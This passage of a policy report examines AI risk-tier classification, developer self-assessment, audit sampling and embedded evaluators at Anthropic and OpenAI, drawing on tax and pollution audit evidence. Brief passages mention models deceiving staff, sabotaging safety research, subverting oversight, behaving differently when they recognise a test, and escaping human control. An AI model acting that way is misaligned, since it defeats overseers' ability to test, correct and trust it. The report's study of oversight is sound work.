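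Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. On 2 November it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it wrote in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed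 from current models.

The last two statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other a trend. Because the policy says "expect", a company can act before the evidence is complete, which is useful when most measurements describe research that has already happened. But a forecast is even harder for outsiders to check than a test score. Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Zinner found no announcement outside the filing. Investors can sue over a prospectus that hides a material risk, which may be one reason the announcement appeared in the filing.

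The public record shows that Anthropic gave METR a less certain assessment than it gave the public, and that it declared the threshold met less than three months after publishing the August report. The record does not show that the company meant to mislead anyone, or that its models had crossed the threshold in July. Acceleration may have increased between July and November.

Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop. The company plans to log and monitor all critical AI development, pursue ambitious security research and test its models for hidden misbehaviour. It also recommends that any developer that reaches the threshold make a strong argument that even state-backed attackers could not misuse or steal its models, but it won't commit to meeting that standard on its own. It does commit to a full external review whenever a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable"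 model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. Because the company declared the threshold met on the basis of a trend, it still has to decide which model, if any, fits that definition. Separately, its plans for this threshold promise external review of its risk reports.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its own framework. OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached this level but could not rule it out. The company introduced measures against misuse by hackers, including extra monitoring and a programme that gives trusted security professionals wider access.

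The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, argued that OpenAI's framework also required safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving staff or sabotaging safety research, and that releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without them broke California's frontier AI law, SB 53. OpenAI told *Fortune* that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had intended these safeguards only for models that combine High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex.

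The two readings differ in one condition:

**Midas Project: safeguards if the model is High in cybersecurity**

**OpenAI: safeguards if the model is High in cybersecurity and has long-range autonomy**

This resembles the disagreement between AI models over the law-enforcement exception for biometric systems, where the result depended on whether one condition was enough. Here, though, the company had written the rule it had to apply and could have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that supported SB 53, told *Fortune* that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

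Even if OpenAI's reading were correct, someone would still have to judge the model's autonomy. The company acknowledged that it had no definitive test for this and had relied on substitute measures and the opinion of internal experts. It was unsure about both the model's hacking ability and its autonomy, but chose the higher classification for hacking and the lower one for autonomy, which removed the need for the disputed safeguards. Motivated reasoning could explain this pattern, but so could stronger evidence on one question than on the other.

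California's attorney general, who enforces SB 53, would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The alleged violation appears to have led to no official finding or penalty.

### Picking the best score

Evidence that developers report tests selectively comes mainly from ordinary benchmarks, where they want high scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Shivalika Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models before releasing Llama 4. It tested them on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. A developer that does this could publish the best result and withhold the rest. If 27 equally good versions have scores that vary randomly with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high. The site's operators disputed parts of the study and said that private testing was open to every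 developer.

Meta's announcement of Llama 4 featured the Arena score of an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version Meta released to the public ranked far lower. Meta disclosed that the score belonged to the experimental version, but a reader could easily have missed the disclosure.

Several testing choices can combine to change a model's score, as OpenAI's o3 shows. In December 2024 OpenAI reported that o3 had solved over 25 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The research group Epoch AI tested the released model the following April and got about 10 percent. Epoch noted that OpenAI may have used more computing power at test time and a different set of problems. The released model was also not the one OpenAI had tested in December. The gap therefore does not prove that either score was wrong.

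Developers have an incentive to get low scores on tests of dangerous capabilities, because a low score can spare them work. The same company could give a model many attempts and ample computing power when it wants to impress customers, but only one attempt when it wants to stay below a threshold. There is little direct evidence that developers do this. An authority could look for it by comparing the settings a company uses in its safety tests with those it uses for the results in its marketing.

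### The developers' case for testing their own models

Developers have the model first, so they can test it during training and before staff start to use it, when a bad result can still change the plan. An outside evaluator usually gets a nearly finished model for a short time. METR had ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. Its report relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks (METR, 2026). METR could not have studied research acceleration without the company's internal data.

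Eliciting a model's full capabilities also takes skill and detailed knowledge of the model. The engineers who trained it know which tools and settings suit it, and they can build a version without safety training to test its weapons-related capabilities. Sharing that version widely would be dangerous. Frequent testing can also leave too little time to improve the methods. Anthropic found this when it repeated its full assessment every three months, and it extended the interval to six.

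These arguments support letting developers run tests, but they are much weaker support for letting developers alone decide what the results mean. An outsider who can see the test logs doesn't need to have trained the model to judge whether a result of 20 out of 50 leaves enough margin. Anthropic itself thinks third parties should probably decide which safety arguments are adequate, ideally for all leading developers at once.

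### What SB 53 and the EU code can enforce

SB 53 turns some voluntary promises into legal duties. A large frontier developer must publish a framework explaining how it sets and assesses capability thresholds, and must follow it. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance, although the law protects reasonable statements made in good faith. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Under the break-even formula from the section on when choosing a lower tier pays, a developer that would save $10 million by skipping a safeguard gains on average unless the chance of a single maximum penalty exceeds 91 percent.

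The law does not set the thresholds, so a developer that promises little or writes a vague framework has fewer ways to break the law than one that makes detailed commitments. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute arose because OpenAI had made a fairly specific promise.

In the EU, providers of models with systemic risk can use a code of practice to show they meet their duties under the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. The code lets providers choose their thresholds but regulates the testing more closely than California does.

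| Developer's choice | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Where to set the threshold | The developer decides and publishes its approach | The provider decides, but must justify it and include a safety margin |
| How much elicitation to do | No minimum standard | Must at least match what realistic attackers could achieve |
| Whether to reword the threshold | Allowed, with the new text and reasons published within 30 days of a material change | Allowed, with reasons recorded and the new text sent to the AI Office |

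The code also addresses who makes the decision inside the company. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that providers must assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the process works. Assigning all four responsibilities to the executive in charge of launching the model would be hard to reconcile with the purpose of this requirement.

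A provider that breaches the code does not automatically breach the Act, because it may show compliance in another way. But the Commission can now evaluate models itself and fine their providers up to the same maximum as for breaches of the high-risk duties.

Companies can also keep their most ambitious promises out of legally enforceable documents. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and addresses SB 53's requirements in a separate compliance framework. A Californian official who wanted to challenge the company's August conclusion would first have to establish whether that framework contains the same threshold. The ban on misleading statements could still apply, but "less than a factor of 2" would be difficult to challenge as misleading because METR itself calculated a factor of 1.97.

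## Choosing which classifications to audit

A handful of companies build models that come near a capability threshold, but thousands of firms may claim that a hiring or exam tool is not high-risk. An authority that can't examine every claim could choose some at random or focus on those that look suspicious. Legislators could also require providers to get approval before release.

### Sixty checks among 3,000 systems

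Suppose providers have claimed the exemption filter for 3,000 systems, and 150 of those claims, or 5 percent, are wrong. If an authority picks 60 of the systems at random and examines each one thoroughly, it has about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.95^60) of finding at least one wrong claim. On average, it will find three.

This gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. If the authority finds three errors, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 14 percent. Narrowing it to two percentage points on either side would take about 400 checks. The estimate will also be too low if auditors miss some errors, a problem the IRS corrects for statistically.

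If each provider has one system, it faces only a 2 percent chance of a check. In the example from the section on when choosing a lower tier pays, a provider facing a €500,000 fine and €17,500 in compliance costs would gain from cheating if its chance of being caught was below 3.4 percent. Checking a new sample of 60 every year would raise that chance to almost 10 percent over five years, which is enough to remove the gain. But if the authority could prove intent against only one in ten of the providers it caught, the chance of being caught over five years would have to be 26 percent, which would take about 175 checks a year. If compliance cost €400,000 and every provider caught paid the fine, the authority would need about 330 checks a year.

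The difference grows with the number of systems. Among 30,000 systems with the same error rate, 60 random checks would still have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error, but each provider's risk of being checked would fall to 0.2 percent. Measuring how often providers misclassify their systems therefore takes far fewer checks than deterring them from doing so.

### Following suspicion

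Now suppose the authority can draw up a list of 300 suspicious systems, such as those whose advertising doesn't match their register entry. One in five of these systems is misclassified, so the list contains 60 of the 150 errors. The authority could divide its 60 checks in several ways.

| Where the 60 checks go | Errors found on average | What the authority learns about the overall error rate |
|---|---|---|
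| All at random | 3 | A rough but unbiased estimate |
| All on the suspicious list | 12 | Nothing about the other 2,700 systems |
| 40 on the list, 20 at random among the rest | About 9 | An unbiased but less precise estimate |

Targeting finds four times as many errors as random selection, but it misses the 90 errors outside the list. A provider that works out what puts a firm on the list can also stay off it.

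In the mixed design, the authority must weight its findings. Each check on the list represents 7.5 systems, and each check outside it represents 135. If the authority finds eight errors on the list and one outside, it estimates 195 errors in total (8 × 7.5 + 135), or 6.5 percent. About half the time it would find none outside the list and estimate 2 percent. The estimates average out to the true 5 percent, but a single error found outside the list raises an estimate by 4.5 points.

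*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) tested such designs on data from real tax audits. The IRS audits about 15,000 randomly chosen returns a year for research, so the researchers knew what an audit of each return had found. They simulated an agency that could audit 600 of more than 10,000 returns a year for nine years and used the results to guide its later choices.

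Selecting tax returns for audit at random recovered $12.7 million, and 53 percent of the audits ended without a change. Always choosing the returns with the highest predicted underpayment recovered $43.6 million, and 37 percent ended without a change. But estimates of average underpayment from these targeted audits were off by 16.4 percent on average. Choosing a tenth of the audited returns at random cut this bias to 6.1 percent and reduced the money recovered by only about 5 percent.

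A more elaborate design gave riskier returns a higher chance of selection and then weighted the results, as in the mixed example. It recovered $41.5 million and its estimates had almost no bias, but they varied so much between simulations that a single one was typically further from the truth than the biased estimate. An authority that needs a reliable figure every year still has to select a good share of its checks at random.

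Random audits also improve targeting. The IRS trains one of its main selection formulas on them, because targeted audits provide data only on taxpayers it already suspected. GAO warns that unless the IRS knows how well its selection models work, it may burden compliant taxpayers and miss noncompliant ones. AI authorities have no past audits of classifications to learn from, so the case for choosing mostly at random is strongest in the first years.

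EU law favours targeted audits, because Article 80 requires a full evaluation only where an authority already has doubts. A random programme would probably have to rely on the separate power to run "appropriate checks", in the text that Mishcon de Reya reproduces. That power falls under the EU's general market surveillance rules, which require a risk-based approach but also mention adequate samples. A doubtful case found in a random check would give the authority grounds for a full evaluation, which it needs before it can fine a provider for deliberate misclassification.

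Neither kind of audit covers providers that never registered because they decided their product had no listed use. To find these providers, an authority would need to sample from another source, such as public contracts, app stores or the exhibitors at a recruitment trade fair.

### Behaviour after an audit

An audit can correct a mistake and also change what the firm does later. Real taxpayers are uncertain about the chance of an audit, so being audited may convince them that another audit is likely. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) point out that the standard economic model of tax evasion predicts no such effect, because taxpayers in the model already know the chance of an audit and learn nothing from being audited.

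British evidence supports this. The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *Who does and doesn't pay taxes* reports that 36 percent of randomly audited self-assessment taxpayers had underpaid for the years 1999 to 2009. Advani, Elming and Shaw (2023), in *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits*, followed more than 53,000 randomly audited returns and found that reported tax stayed higher for five years after an audit. This change in behaviour produced between 60 and 65 percent of the revenue from an audit. Only taxpayers whose returns contained errors changed what they reported.

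Advani (2019) found that, counting later payments, random tax audits nearly covered their costs, while targeted ones brought in four to six times what they cost. A random check of AI systems would bring in no comparable revenue, so the authority would have to justify it by what it learned and the wrong classifications it corrected. The lasting effect of audits may carry over better, because a provider that has had to reclassify one product has good reason to recheck its others.

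### The Danish experiment

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports the best-known test of audits and audit threats, using a representative sample of over 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half of them and did not audit the rest. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups. Some letters said an audit was certain, and others said that half the recipients would be audited.

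The audits found almost no evasion on income that someone else, such as an employer or a bank, had already reported to the authority, but a lot on income that only the taxpayer reported. Evasion was modest overall because most Danish income is reported by someone other than the taxpayer.

Both the earlier audits and the letters led people to report more of their self-reported income. Neither affected income with third-party reports, because there was hardly any evasion to deter. The random assignment makes this strong evidence that audits and threats change reporting. The comparison between the two kinds of income is weaker evidence, since people were not randomly assigned to be employees or self-employed. But the difference is so large that the two groups would have to differ greatly in honesty to explain it.

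### The American tax gap

American figures show the same contrast. The IRS's *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024) estimates that Americans misreport 1 percent of income when an employer reports it and withholds tax, and 6 percent when a third party reports it without withholding. They misreport 55 percent of income that is subject to little or no such reporting, like the profits of a one-person business. That income accounts for $179 billion of the $381 billion that individuals failed to pay because they understated their tax.

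The percentages come from audits of 2014 to 2016 returns, and the projections assume that behaviour has not changed since. The percentages also include honest mistakes, which are easier to make when calculating business profits than when copying a wage from a form. Even tax officials with decades of audit data find it hard to separate honest mistakes from fraud. GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026) puts annual losses from fraud between $116 billion and $304 billion.

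EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest* reports that the 2022 figures were still the latest in mid-November. The IRS has delayed an update due in autumn 2025 while it reviews its methods. Johnson, who was the agency's chief data officer when it published the 2022 figures, warns in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that the delay makes it harder to tell whether recent staff changes have affected compliance. An AI authority would face the same difficulty if it suspended its random checks in a year of budget cuts.

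### Third-party records for AI

Nobody sends an AI authority the equivalent of a wage statement, but several existing records could do part of the job.

| Record | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud bills | How much compute a developer used | Little use for judging what a hiring tool does |
| Customers' contracts | What the customer paid the software to do | The customer may also prefer the lower tier |
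| Marketing | The purpose the provider advertises | The provider writes it and can change it |
| Incident reports and complaints | Harm from a supposedly minor tool | Few people know that a tool affected them |

Cloud bills are the closest equivalent to a wage statement, because another company produces them for its own reasons and the developer can't easily alter them. They are useful for checking whether a model crosses a compute threshold, although a developer that uses its own data centre won't have these bills.

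Customers' contracts matter more for the exemption filter, but customers are less reliable sources than employers are for wages. The Spanish firms' business customers did not want to help them hide revenue. But an employer that uses a high-risk hiring tool has its own duties under the AI Act, including human oversight and telling workers about the system, so it saves money when the provider chooses the lower tier.

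An authority could reduce this problem by asking customers how they use a system, not which tier it belongs in. It could question ten customers of each system it samples. For the CV tool, it could ask employers whether they sort applicants by any column the software produces, and how many applications a recruiter usually opens. Employers who don't know each other are unlikely to coordinate their answers. If eight say they sort by "years of relevant experience", the CV firm can't easily maintain that its tool only copies details.

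Marketing comes from the provider rather than a third party, but customers and web archives keep old copies. It takes very little effort to read, and software could compare thousands of sales pages with register entries to build the list of suspicious classifications.

Incident reports are missing for misclassified systems, where an authority most needs them. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, so a provider that wrongly classifies its system outside the high-risk tier also avoids this duty. Anyone can complain to a market surveillance authority, but New York's two complaints in two years suggest that rejected applicants rarely know enough to do so.

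### Approval before release

If providers needed approval before using the exemption, all of them would be checked, and none could profit from a product while a wrong classification went unnoticed. At a week per system, 3,000 reviews would take about 67 full-time staff for a year. If each system also had two updates a year that needed review, the figure would be about 200.

Delay would be the larger cost for many firms, because the EU is already short of approved assessors for the systems that need one.

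Approval would also be less thorough than it sounds, because a reviewer sees the product before anyone uses it and depends heavily on the provider's description. Official approval did not prevent the problems with the German banks' risk models or the 737 MAX. In a random check a year after release, auditors can see what customers do with the product.

As a compromise, the European Parliament's 2023 version of the AI Act required a provider that thought its system posed no significant risk to notify the authority, which then had three months to object. The provider could release the system in the meantime but risked a fine if its classification was wrong. Confident providers would not have had to wait, but the authority would still have needed enough officials to read every notification. The final Act replaced this procedure with registration.

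### Public reasons

A public register lets competitors, journalists and customers do some of the authority's work. Its value depends on what providers have to enter, and the 2026 amendments no longer require a summary of their reasons. The European Parliament and Council said registration remains "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but wanted the required entry to be more proportionate.

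Putting the reasons back would add little work for providers, who must write them down anyway. Publishing them could cause some trouble for firms with trade secrets, and dishonest providers could copy wording that had gone unchallenged. But outsiders can test a specific reason. Reporters could notice that the US health department had replaced "triaging" with "structuring" in its inventory only because both descriptions were public. This is one anecdote, and there are no figures on how often public reasons expose a wrong classification.

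### Starting in the higher tier

The AI Act and the American rules for federal agencies both presume that listed uses belong in the higher tier, but let the provider or agency overturn that presumption on its own. A stricter default would keep the system in the higher tier until an authority agreed to move it. The EU does this for general-purpose models above its compute threshold, which stay in the higher tier while the Commission considers a rebuttal.

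The drawback is over-classification. With 3,000 systems and a 5 percent error rate, a default that nobody could rebut would place 2,850 systems in the wrong tier to correct 150. At €17,500 each, honest providers would spend about €50 million, or €332,500 for every error corrected. That could be worth paying for software that decides who gets asylum, where a mistake is hard to reverse, but hardly for tools that convert file formats. If half the providers of listed systems misclassified them, the cost would fall to €17,500 per error. Legislators would need a random sample to estimate the actual error rate.

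### Advance rulings

A provider that is honestly unsure how to classify a product would benefit from a binding answer before building it. European customs law has long offered this to importers, who classify their own goods and face a tariff that depends on the category. A firm can request a ruling called binding tariff information. Customs authorities normally have 120 days to decide, and the ruling then binds them and the firm throughout the EU for three years.

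Two weaknesses of the customs system would matter for AI. First, some importers have sought rulings in several countries to get the most favourable one, a practice known as "BTI shopping". AI firms could do the same, because the AI Act also has a different authority in each member state. A shared database of rulings and refusals would make this harder. Second, a ruling covers only the goods the firm described. A shoe stays the same for three years, but the CV firm could add its column for relevant experience a month after receiving its answer, so a ruling on software would have to lapse when the software's function changes.

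South Korea's confirmation procedure, which can take up to 60 days, is the closest AI equivalent, but it is too new to show whether it reduces errors. In the EU, providers may get similar advice in regulatory sandboxes, where an authority supervises a product during development. The Parliament and Council have given member states until August 2027 to open at least one each. Sandboxes take a limited number of projects and require more from the firm than asking a short question would.

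### Lower penalties for coming forward

Under Article 80, a provider that misclassifies a system by honest mistake is not fined even if it waits for the authority to find the error, so it has little reason to report it sooner. A discount for self-reporting would encourage providers to come forward only if they faced a larger fine for waiting.

The IRS makes this distinction for companies that have treated employees as contractors. Under its Voluntary Classification Settlement Program, a company that agrees to treat the workers as employees in future pays roughly a tenth of one year's employment tax on them, without interest or penalties. The IRS then does not audit how the company classified those workers in earlier years. A company already under an employment tax audit can't join.

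An AI version could waive fines for providers that reclassify before the authority contacts them and impose a modest fixed charge on those that wait, whatever their intent. Staff costs would be small, but the charge would fall on some honest firms and might push nervous ones into the higher tier. A generous offer would also let a dishonest provider sell its product cheaply for two years and then confess. The American programme does not fully solve either problem, and its record offers little evidence about AI because payroll records make the violation much easier to find.

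### Raising duties gradually

The designs so far don't reduce the jump in cost between tiers. In the earlier example, the CV firm's new column would earn €8,000 but trigger duties costing €17,500. Suppose an intermediate tier required only a test for bias and a record of how the software decides which jobs are relevant, at a cost of €5,000. An honest firm would then add the column and gain €3,000. A dishonest firm that hid the column would save €5,000 rather than €17,500, so with a €500,000 fine, the break-even chance of detection would fall from 3.4 to 1 percent.

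More tiers also create more boundaries to dispute, and firms may cluster at each one, as carmakers did under the US Gas Guzzler Tax. Obligations that increase smoothly avoid this clustering, but they must be tied to something measurable. Testing requirements for developers of large models could grow with training compute. The same approach wouldn't work for hiring tools, because no one can measure how "preparatory" a tool is.

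The EU has introduced some gradation by company size. Small mid-caps now get lower maximum fines and simplified documentation, the latter partly so that growing companies don't suddenly face the rules for large ones. This eases the jump in requirements as a firm grows, but not the jump when its product moves into a higher risk tier. Company size doesn't determine a product's effects, since a small firm's scoring tool can reject as many applicants as a large firm's.

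## Who audits, who pays and what the auditor may see

Few authorities have enough staff to check the classifications they select for review, so governments often rely on private auditors and let each company choose and pay its own. An auditor who wants repeat business then has a reason to report what the client would like to hear.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested what happens when a regulator removes that reason. No comparable experiment on AI audits seems to exist.

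### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to submit an audit every year. The plant hires an audit firm, which visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the air and waste water, and sends its readings to the state pollution board. On paper, the rules for auditors were strict. They had to renew their certificates every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports.

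Prices suggested that many auditors were not taking all the measurements. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000.

The experiment covered all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that were subject to these audits. During 2009 and 2010, 240 of them stayed under the old system. The other 233, selected at random, came under new rules:

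- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor. These second measurements are back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

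### Readings just under the limit

Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system, without telling the auditors this could happen. The results for airborne particles, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, differed greatly from what the auditors had reported.

| Particle readings at plants under the old system | Auditors | Back-checks |
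|---|---|---|
| Between 75 and 100 percent of the limit | 73% | 19% |
| Above the limit | 7% | 59% |

The auditors' readings bunched just below the limit, as the revenue of Spanish firms does below €6 million. The back-checks found no such cluster, which points to auditors inventing or altering figures rather than plants cleaning their emissions just enough to comply. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limit.

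The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Some misreporting remained. Auditors still placed 39 percent of particle readings just under the limit, compared with 14 percent in the back-checks. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

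About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group contributed to this gap, and capping the highest readings cuts the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14.

Almost all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. The pollution board's enforcement habits probably explain this. When a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, the board threatened closure or cut off its utilities over 70 percent of the time. For plants less than 50 percent over the limit, it did so less than 10 percent of the time. Honest reports seem to have changed plants' behavior only where the board was likely to act on them.

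Around 30 percent of the plants filed no audit in a given year, and the new rules did not significantly change that share. Better auditors can't fix this problem, because they can only improve the reports that plants submit.

### Which part of the package worked

Each plant got either the whole package or none of it, so the experiment measures the effect of the combination but not of any single part. Duflo and colleagues have weaker evidence on two of the parts. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. Some other change at that time could have caused the jump, although the other plants showed no similar one. Auditors who had recently had a back-check also reported more accurately at plants under the old system, perhaps because they began to expect checks there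 too.

The researchers argue that the parts depend on each other. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings. Back-checks have less effect if the plant can reward a lenient auditor with next year's contract, and random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the measurements. The argument rests on economic reasoning rather than an experimental result, but a regulator who copied only the cheapest part would be taking a risk.

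The researchers estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant, including what plants spent on cleaner equipment, and tentatively put the benefits at $7,300. Two years was too short to learn whether back-checkers would eventually collude with auditors.

### Breast implants that nobody tested

European medical device law, which belongs to the same family of product rules as the AI Act, failed seriously in the case of the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone that was not approved for medical use. About 300,000 women, or more, received its implants. PIP had chosen and paid the German certification company TÜV Rheinland to assess its quality system, as the law allowed.

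According to a 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always after giving notice, and never examined its business records or ordered tests of the implants. PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the visits. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, and a court later sentenced PIP's founder to four years in prison.

A patient argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown TÜV what PIP was buying. The Court of Justice held that assessors had no general legal duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to act if they had evidence of a problem. French appeal judges found TÜV negligent in 2021, though TÜV maintains that PIP deceived it too.

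Even an honest assessor could have missed the fraud on announced visits to a factory that had prepared for them, so the case doesn't show that TÜV was lenient to keep its fee.

The EU responded with stricter rules, first in 2013 and then in a regulation that has applied since 2021. Assessors now see more of the product, because they must make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test samples. A lead auditor should not normally audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row, and manufacturers must disclose earlier applications to other assessors. But the manufacturer still chooses and pays its assessor, so the financial relationship that Gujarat changed remains largely the same in the EU.

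### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, two leading AI developers began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team now has employee-like access and will publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic also gave the team's six evaluators equipment and workspace.

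OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Transluce, a non-profit, has published its terms in unusual detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the evaluators | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose Transluce and must approve its embedded staff |
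| Who pays | Mainly METR's donors; METR has said it does not charge developers for evaluations | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| What they can see | Internal tools and systems, almost on a par with Anthropic's own risk assessment team | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety documents, for six weeks |
| Who may redact | Anthropic can require some redactions | OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information |
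| Whether they may publish | Yes, without a company veto | Yes, but no results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Apollo Research studies whether AI models deceive their developers. Six of its evaluators will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models try to subvert their training or oversight, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Their access is limited to an agreed scope.

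Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. Transluce also says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It expects a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, although the two sides have not settled the details.

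Anthropic also has an arrangement closer to Gujarat's old system. It will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly to test its models and safeguards. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither exists yet.

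### How they compare with Gujarat

None of these arrangements assigns evaluators at random. Each developer picked its own, and OpenAI also screens the individuals for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Screening is reasonable for people who will handle valuable secrets, but an outside body could do it.

METR and Transluce are funded more like the auditors under Gujarat's new rules, since neither depends on a fee from the company it examines. They still depend on the company for access. Under the Gujarat rules, a plant could not dismiss an auditor whose report it disliked, but an AI developer can decline to renew an agreement.

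Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that the standards for financial auditors would probably require METR to withdraw.

METR has nevertheless publicly disagreed with the conclusion on AI research in Anthropic's August risk report. One disagreement can't show how METR would behave if a harsher finding put its access at risk, but it is more independence than auditors usually showed under Gujarat's old system.

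No outsider routinely rechecks these evaluators' work. Anthropic could ask two of them to examine the same question separately, but it would be choosing both the question and the evaluators. For the check to be independent, an outside body would have to select a random sample of the evaluators' findings and have a second team repeat the work.

Paying auditors for accuracy would be the hardest part of the Gujarat scheme to copy. Back-checks there produced a number to compare with the auditor's. But two honest experts can disagree about whether a model poses a serious risk, or whether a hiring tool's task is "preparatory", so a bonus for matching the second expert would reward auditors for guessing what others will say.

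A lottery would also be difficult with so few qualified evaluators, and learning how a developer works takes time. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor has to put a lot of work into understanding a client. A public body could assign an evaluator to a developer for three years, pay the evaluator from a levy on all developers, and let neither side end the assignment early without a published reason.

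### Why developers limit what evaluators can reveal

Anthropic says it does not publish all its safety evidence because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information on computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Embedding evaluators is meant to solve this problem by letting them study the evidence in private and publish their reasoning and conclusions.

Security is a strong reason to withhold something like a test on making a nerve agent, where the questions themselves may be dangerous. Commercial secrecy is a better argument against publishing evidence than against showing it to a regulator, because the AI Act requires EU authorities to keep trade secrets confidential.

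Redactions don't always matter much. Four developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR stated that, apart from exceptions marked in the report, the developers had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. But METR's November study of Anthropic was heavily redacted, under terms that let the company remove any non-public information.

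Evaluators have mostly accepted such limits in return for the right to describe them. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to say whether they depended on redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It will also give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. In Gujarat, the full report went to a regulator that could shut the plant down.

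Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is not enough for an evaluator to see the evidence privately and publish only its conclusions. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might escape human control, so other experts need to see the evidence to develop standards and challenge the evaluator's judgement. This objection is most serious for the capability thresholds of the largest models. It matters less for a hiring tool, which an outsider can buy and test.

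Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues mainly that tests of a nearly finished model miss dangers that arise while a company is training it or using it internally. Some risks also depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. A model may behave differently if it recognises a test. But *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), from the same group, warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if they lack resources or their findings don't influence the developer's decisions.

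### What checking a tier would take

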